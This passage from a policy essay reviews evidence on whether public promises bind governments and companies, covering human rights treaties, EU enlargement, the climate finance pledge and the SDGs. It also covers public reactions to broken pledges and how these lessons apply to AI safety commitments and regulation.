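- **Correcting the measure of abuse.** Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argued that monitoring organisations have become stricter over time. A state whose police now behave better can therefore receive the same score as before. After he corrected for this, ratification went with more respect for human rights.

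Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had checked whether better reporting could explain their result. In a sample of 15 states, they found that the State Department did not systematically write more about torture after a state ratified the convention. But they looked only at the three years on either side of ratification, too short a period to detect a standard that rises everywhere over decades.

Together, the later studies make it doubtful that ratification itself causes more abuse. Simmons's claim that treaties help under some conditions is more plausible, although she notes that her statistics are strictly correlations. Even by her account, a treaty does little unless people in the country can use it.

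### How the European Union was held to its words

Governments sometimes keep a promise they would rather not keep because someone quotes it to them in front of an audience they care about. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment, and in *The Community Trap* (2001) he used it to explain why the European Union agreed to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe.

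He first asked what would have happened if governments had bargained only over their interests. Germany and some other members wanted to admit the applicants, which were close neighbours. France, Spain, Portugal, Greece and others had more to lose, since poor farming countries would compete for subsidies and dilute their influence. Admission required unanimity, so any member could block it. The applicants could not pressure them, because they needed the EU's market far more than the EU needed theirs. The likely bargain was a trade agreement without membership, which is what the EU offered in 1991. Yet at Copenhagen in 1993 its leaders promised membership to countries that met certain conditions, and eight of these countries joined in 2004.

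Schimmelfennig's explanation is that the reluctant members were trapped by what they and their predecessors had said for decades:

1. The founding treaty of 1957 called on the other peoples of Europe who shared its ideals to join, and during the Cold War Western leaders blamed the Iron Curtain for the division of the continent.
2. When communism collapsed, the new democracies quoted these statements, and so did the European Commission and the governments that favoured enlargement. They could also point to Greece, Spain and Portugal, which had joined after their own dictatorships fell.
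3. The reluctant governments could hardly say in public that they wanted to keep democracies out to protect their subsidies, because that would have exposed their earlier words as insincere.
4. They therefore accepted enlargement in principle and fought over its timing and cost.

The opponents gave in without changing their minds about their interests, because open refusal had become embarrassing. They also got favourable terms. Farmers in the new member states at first received a quarter of the direct payments that Western farmers got, and existing members could restrict workers from the new ones for up to seven years.

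Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova offered a simpler explanation in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* (2003). They argued that existing members expected enlargement to bring long-term economic and political gains at a modest cost. This explains Germany's support better than Greece's or Portugal's silence. But if the cost to the reluctant members was small, even mild embarrassment could outweigh it.

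Entrapment seems to need a community whose members will keep dealing with one another and value their standing in it. The earlier statements must be public and clearly apply to the case, and someone the community listens to has to quote them. It also helps if opponents lack a respectable excuse, but opponents of Turkish membership found one. The European Community had recognised the possibility of Turkey joining in 1963, and negotiations opened in 2005, but they stalled, at first largely over Cyprus. As Turkey's government became more authoritarian, opponents could cite the same democratic principles that had helped the eastern applicants. In 2018 EU ministers said the negotiations were at a standstill.

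### One hundred billion dollars a year

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The promise included an amount and a date, but not each country's share or the kinds of money that would count.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracked the pledge at the request of the countries that made it. By its count they mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, and first passed the target in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. More than two-thirds of the public money in 2022 was loans, which the OECD counted at face value.

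Oxfam, the development charity, counted only the benefit to the recipient and gave less weight to projects in which climate was a minor aim. If a country borrows $100 million on terms that save it $30 million compared with a commercial loan, the OECD counts $100 million, while Oxfam counts at most $30 million. Oxfam put the true value for 2022 at between $28 billion and $35 billion. By that measure, rich countries had still not kept the promise two years after the deadline. The Copenhagen text did not settle which method to use, so both sides could claim to be following the text.

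Countries could also fall short easily because they had no set national shares. ODI, a British think tank, has calculated that the United States provided far less than a fair share based on its income, population and past emissions. But it had not promised any particular share, so it was not formally in default.

The delay gave developing countries an argument they could use at every later conference. Shortly before the Glasgow conference in 2021, rich countries published a plan in which they expected to reach the target in 2023. In the final decision at Glasgow, countries noted "with deep regret" that rich countries had missed the target and urged them to at least double their adaptation funding by 2025. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for $1 trillion. The shortfall surely increased mistrust, but it is hard to say whether it made any country promise smaller emission cuts. Developing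 countries would have had good reasons to ask for more money even if the first $100 billion had arrived on time.

The unkept promise also became the minimum for the next one. In Paris in 2015, with the target still unmet, governments agreed to set a new one by 2025 "from a floor of" $100 billion a year. At Baku in November 2024 they settled on at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had wanted $1.3 trillion, which the agreement includes only as an amount for all public and private actors to work towards. An Indian negotiator called the deal an optical illusion. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what about $229 billion bought in 2024.

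Rich countries did not go below the minimum amount, but they loosened their commitment. In 2009 they committed to mobilise the money jointly, while in 2024 they agreed only to take the lead in mobilising it. The United States, the largest economy among them, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

### Goals that changed the vocabulary

In 2015 all 193 members of the United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 goals and 169 targets that mostly run to 2030 and include ending extreme poverty and hunger. The goals are not legally binding, and governments report their progress in voluntary reviews. According to the UN's 2025 progress report, about 35 per cent of the targets with enough data were on track or making moderate progress, and 18 per cent had gone backwards.

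Biermann and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals*, reviewed more than 3,000 studies published between 2016 and April 2021 for changes in how people talk about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions and their spending. Most of the effects they found were on language. Governments, cities and companies had adopted the vocabulary of the goals but had seldom passed new laws or moved money because of them. Some had picked the goals that matched what they were already doing. Campaigners in some countries did use the goals to demand explanations from their governments.

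The review covers less than six years of a fifteen-year programme, and studying speeches is easier than proving that a global goal led a finance ministry to change a budget. Even so, governments are harder to hold to the development goals than to the climate finance pledge. Rich governments could be asked every year where the $100 billion was, but a government with 169 targets can nearly always name one that it is meeting.

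### What carries over to AI and weapons

In these four fields, promises had the most effect when someone with a stake in them could use them against the government that made them. Lawyers and campaigners did this in Israel and Colombia, as did EU applicants with allies among the member states and countries waiting for promised money in the climate talks. It helped if the text was specific and if the government had to return to the same court, council or conference. Promises had the least effect where a government could choose its own measure of success or where its critics were in prison.

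These conditions carry over fairly well to AI promises that a government can keep alone, such as Britain's promised law. Simmons expected human rights treaties to achieve little in stable democracies because citizens there already had most of the rights. That reason does not apply to AI in Britain, which still has no law of the kind Labour promised. Campaigners there have a motive and the freedom to organise, but they have had no duty that they could ask a court to enforce. Lawyers in Israel could rely on such a duty, and California's law now provides one for safety frameworks.

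It is harder to hold governments to promises about weapons. A government that stops torturing prisoners does not usually become weaker against a neighbour, but one that gives up a useful weapon may. A government under pressure to disarm can therefore point to a rival that refuses to give up the same weapon. The nuclear powers have used this excuse for decades, while the opponents of EU enlargement had no comparable one. A court or parliament can hold its own government to a promise, but it cannot make Russia or China accept one.

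Domestic pressure also restrains some rivals more than others. On Simmons's account, campaigners can do little in a stable autocracy, so if Russia and Germany made the same pledge, it would in practice restrain mainly Germany. That gives democratic governments a reason to make their promises conditional on what others do, as AI companies already do with their safety thresholds.

Entrapment may still work among countries that depend on one another, such as the members of the EU or NATO. They could hold one another to a common standard of human control over weapons, much as the eastern applicants held the EU to its principles. Entrapment is unlikely to work at Geneva, where the main rivals have little standing with one another to lose.

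Climate finance suggests another way around the veto. When one rich country pays too little, the others can still pay, and every additional dollar helps. Some promises about AI work the same way. A group of governments can fund testing institutes, share incident reports or adopt common purchasing rules without waiting for a rival, though a weapons ban is harder to carry out in part.

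## What broken promises do to public trust and support for regulation

Most people hear only that a government or company did not deliver on a promise, if they hear about it at all. A common worry is that this makes them cynical, and that their cynicism weakens later safety rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, because voters who no longer believe companies' promises might, for example, demand a law instead.

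### Do people notice?

In early 2014 the British Election Study asked people about six promises that the Conservatives or Liberal Democrats had made before entering government together in 2010. *Trust and citizens' evaluations of promise keeping* (Thomson and Brandenburg, 2018) compares the answers with the record. The Liberal Democrats had promised to scrap university tuition fees and then agreed to treble them, and 80 per cent of respondents said the party had not kept the promise. Sixty-one per cent said the Conservatives had not kept their promise to cut net migration. When a promise had been at least partly kept, respondents at the bottom of a political knowledge scale had a 0.55 chance of recognising this, compared with 0.71 for those at the top.

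Those promises were famous. The tuition fees decision led to student demonstrations and a public apology from the Liberal Democrats. Labour's failure to introduce its promised AI bill has caused nothing similar, so probably far fewer people know about it.

People judge governments much more harshly when asked about promises in general. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021), a German foundation, checks how many specific promises in each coalition agreement the government has carried out, and commissions polls asking how many promises people think governments carry out. The table combines its figures with those in *Better Than Its Reputation* (2019), an earlier brief in the series, and *Mehr Koalition wagen* (Vehrkamp and Matthieß, 2023).

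| Survey | What the coalition had done | Public: all or a large part are kept | Public: few or hardly any are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | At least partly kept 79% by the end of its term | 14% | 37% |
| June 2019 | At least partly kept 52% and begun 14% halfway through | 10% | 44% |
| September 2021 | At least partly kept 78% by the end of its term | 22% | 26% |
| July 2023 | At least partly kept 38% and begun 26% halfway through | 12% | 43% |

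The gap is real but easy to exaggerate. In 2019, 35 per cent of respondents answered "about half", which is a fair answer for a government halfway through its term. The German question was also about coalition treaties in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of earlier governments.

Public belief in government promises also changed much more than governments' record of keeping them. The share of people who thought governments kept most of their promises more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, although the coalitions formed in 2013 and 2018 kept almost the same share of theirs. The Bertelsmann Stiftung thought the good record had plausibly contributed to the rise, but also noted that the partners had stopped quarrelling in public. Vehrkamp and Matthieß blamed the later decline on open quarrels between the SPD, Greens and FDP. If they are right, a government that argues in public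 can lose more credibility than one that quietly drops a promise.

Voters and researchers also differ in what they count as a promise. Thomson and Brandenburg cite interviews by the Swedish political scientist Elin Naurin, who found that citizens understand promises broadly and loosely. Researchers leave out a statement such as "we will make AI safe" because nobody can check it, but a voter may well remember it as a promise and conclude that the government broke it.

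### Distrust can come first

People who distrust a party are more likely to think it broke its word, even when it did not. Thomson and Brandenburg showed this with an experiment in the same survey. Just over 2,600 randomly chosen respondents read that parties had made "promises", and a similar number read about the same policies as "proposals", with no mention of parties. On health spending, 48 per cent of the first group said the government had not kept the promise at all, while 38 per cent of the second said it had not adopted the proposal. The wording made the most difference to people who trusted the governing parties least, and none to those who trusted them a lot.

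Among people who read about promises, the chance of recognising one that had been at least partly kept was 0.54 for the least trusting and 0.83 for the most trusting. If a government at least partly kept ten promises, the least trusting voters would recognise about five as kept and the most trusting about eight. A survey comparing trust with the number of broken promises people saw would then find a strong link, even though the government had broken none.

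Trust could still partly result from past performance, since the survey measured it by asking whether a party would do a good job in government. Trust and the perception of broken promises probably influence each other, so a poll showing that cynical people see many broken promises cannot establish which came first.

### What a broken promise costs

Matthieß's *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* (2020) linked governing parties' records of keeping promises to their later vote shares. Thomson and Schneider have since extended the analysis, using data on 69 elections in 14 countries between 1977 and 2015. Governing parties lost an average of 4.6 percentage points from one election to the next. Their model predicts almost no loss for a party that kept every promise and a loss of about 5 points for one that broke 40 per cent of them. The link was clear only in countries with at least average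 exposure to the world economy. The same problems may cause a government both to break promises and to lose votes, although the model accounts for unemployment and inflation.

Thomson and Schneider warn that disappointed voters turn to populists, become cynical or disengage. But lost votes are weak evidence of cynicism, because a voter who leaves one mainstream party for another over a broken promise is holding the first party to account, which requires some faith that the second will do better.

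Experiments can isolate the effect of a broken promise from everything else a government does. In 2024, 1,407 Americans read about a fictional state politician from their own party who promised the corporate tax policy they favoured. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated his likeability at 6.75 if he kept the promise and 4.37 if he broke it, a gap of 2.38 points. The gap was still 1.84 points among respondents who also read that a global downturn or companies moving abroad had made the policy harder to carry out.

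This weakens the idea that governments risk little by making empty promises when they face foreign obstacles. The earlier decision model assumed, with invented numbers, that a foreign veto cuts the chance of blame from 0.8 to 0.2. If a veto reduced blame only as much as the excuse did here, by a little under a quarter, the chance would be about 0.62. The expected loss would then be 0.6 × 0.62 × 10, or about 3.7, which is more than the gain of 2, so the government would do better to stay silent.

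But the politician in the experiment cast the vote himself. Voters may see that a minister who supports a treaty that Russia blocks has done what was possible. In *Better Than Its Reputation*, among Germans who thought there could be acceptable reasons for breaking a promise, 82 per cent accepted a compromise with a coalition partner as a reason, but only 42 per cent accepted changed political or social circumstances.

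The American experiment also mixed two disappointments, because the politician who broke his word was voting against a policy the respondent wanted. *Pledge-based accountability* (Markwat, 2021) found that most voters care whether parties keep promises, but care even more whether decisions match their own preferences. *Asymmetric Accountability* (Naurin, Soroka and Markwat, 2019) reports two experiments on real pledges, with about 13,000 and 10,000 people, in which broken pledges often affected views of the government more than kept ones did. On this evidence, a government that keeps most of its promises may still lose support over the few it breaks.

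Other recent work finds smaller effects. In *When Do Broken Campaign Promises Matter?*, Zoizner and Amsalem (2025) ran four experiments with 7,030 people in two countries. Broken promises lowered leaders' ratings on that issue but hardly changed their overall ratings, and people made excuses for leaders on their own side. A broken AI pledge might therefore make voters doubt a government's word on AI without much changing their general opinion of it.

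Only some of this research measures trust directly. In *Do Election Pledges Matter?*, Bytzek, Dupont and colleagues (2024) questioned 841 Germans twice in March 2017. Some learned that the government had broken most of its pledges, others that it had kept most of them, and a control group learned neither. Trust fell in the first group and rose in the second, but the information changed trust only among people who had been satisfied with the government or who thought pledge-keeping relevant. The researchers had expected a floor effect, because people who already distrust the government have little trust left to lose.

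The message was also blunter than most news. In an earlier test with 470 people, Bytzek and colleagues described the same record as either 70 per cent of pledges kept or 30 per cent broken, and found no significant overall difference in trust. A single unkept pledge on autonomous weapons would presumably reduce trust less than news that a government had broken most of its promises.

### Empty threats and foreign commitments

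Most experiments on foreign policy promises test Fearon's claim that leaders face audience costs, or domestic political penalties, for backing down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked 1,127 American adults about an invented crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out, others that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval was 16 percentage points higher for the president who had made the threat. Disapproval rose further if he had escalated before backing down.

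Later work narrowed the result. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that a president who cited new information when backing down lost less public support. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, showed that some respondents punished the president for threatening force in the first place, not for going back on his word. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found little evidence in historical crises that audience costs mattered much, partly because leaders avoid clear threats and the public cares more about the substance of policy than about consistency.

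Kertzer and Brutger's result matters for pledges to ban a weapon because voters who never wanted a ban may welcome its failure. The average reaction to a broken pledge can therefore be close to zero even if some voters are furious. Similarly, Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, found that news of a leader breaking a trade agreement mattered mainly to people who had no firm opinion on trade.

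### Does distrust weaken support for rules?

Low trust in government has been linked to weaker support for some policies. Hetherington (2005), in *Why Trust Matters*, argued that falling trust in government made Americans less willing to back programmes that required them to make sacrifices for other people. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2019), using a survey of 23 European countries, found that belief in climate change was much more strongly associated with support for fossil fuel taxes where political trust was high than where it was low.

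Distrust can also increase demand for rules. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer compared countries and found more regulation where people had less trust in one another and in business. They argued that people who expect companies to cheat want the state to control those companies, even if they think the state is corrupt. Trust in other people and trust in government can change separately. ntv's *Zusammenhalt erholt sich von Corona-Krise* (2026) reported that trust in the German government was falling while social cohesion was recovering.

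The two findings are compatible if people judge a policy by who pays for it and whom it restrains. A fossil fuel tax takes money from voters and gives it to the government, so voters who distrust the government have a reason to oppose it. A safety law for frontier AI mostly restrains a few large companies. Voters who distrust those companies have a reason to want the law, and those who distrust the government may doubt it will work but still not oppose it. Cynicism could therefore do less harm to an AI law when it needs public support than later, when a regulator needs people to believe its findings.

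### When a promise makes a law seem unnecessary

A new promise may hurt a law's chances more than a broken one does. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can head off strict environmental rules by adopting milder ones themselves. In experiments covering six issues in all, modest voluntary programmes reduced support for stricter government rules among voters, activists and government officials, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Malhotra wrote for Stanford GSB (2019) that firms may be signalling that they are solving the problem themselves, so burdensome rules are unnecessary.

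The result for activists and officials may be the most relevant to AI, because these groups draft and press for bills. It also suggests that pledges signed by a whole industry deserve closer scrutiny than those of a single firm. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, while the White House accord of 2026 covers only six.

*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments on a different kind of easy alternative. In one of them, about 70 per cent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, but about 55 per cent did when they could also choose to enrol households in green energy by default. The default would have cut emissions far less than the tax. The drop in support disappeared when people learned how little the default would achieve and how modest the tax's cost would be.

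A similar effect appears when people think about their own efforts. Werfel (2017) surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident and asked a randomly chosen group to list the steps they had taken to save energy. People in that group were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, particularly if they had taken many steps.

Voluntary action by companies can also build support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) describes two possible effects in two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The public may decide that companies are managing the problem and see less need for a law, or company practice may increase support for a law that requires it. The California legislature followed the second path in SB 53, which requires safety frameworks that some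 companies had already adopted voluntarily.

The climate experiments compare having an easy measure with not having one, so they cannot show what happens once the measure fails. Learning of the failure could restore demand for a law, just as learning how little the green default achieved restored support for the tax. The delay may still matter, because if a government drops a bill when a pledge looks sufficient and the pledge fails three years later, the bill has to start again.

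### What people want done about AI

Public trust is low, but support for regulation is strong. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Yet 58 per cent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent worried that it would go too far. At least 20 per cent must have both lacked confidence in the government and worried that it would do too little, since 62 and 58 add up to 120.

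Gallup reported in 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 70 per cent of people thought AI regulation necessary and 43 per cent thought existing laws adequate. Trust in governments varies, and a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. These surveys came before the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026, but most Americans were still worried about companies' safety efforts in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that September.

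Low trust currently goes with more demand for binding AI rules, at least across whole populations. This does not prove that distrust causes the demand, since people who think AI is dangerous may both distrust its makers and want laws. Support is so broad that a 15-point drop, like the one in the carbon tax experiment, would still leave about 65 per cent of Americans in favour by Gallup's measure. If pledges weaken AI regulation, they are therefore more likely to do so by giving ministers an excuse to delay, or by leading activists to turn to other subjects, than by losing the support of the public majority.

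No published study has directly tested what a broken AI pledge does to trust or to support for regulation. Researchers could do so fairly easily by randomly dividing people into four groups, telling one nothing, and telling the other three respectively that companies had made, kept or broken a safety promise. Everyone would then say how much they trusted the companies and the government, and whether they wanted a law. If about 80 per cent already support a law, roughly 1,000 people per group, or 4,000 in total, would be enough to detect a five-point change in most cases. Half of each group could read "promise" and the other half "proposal", as in the British survey, to see how much of the reaction comes from the word.
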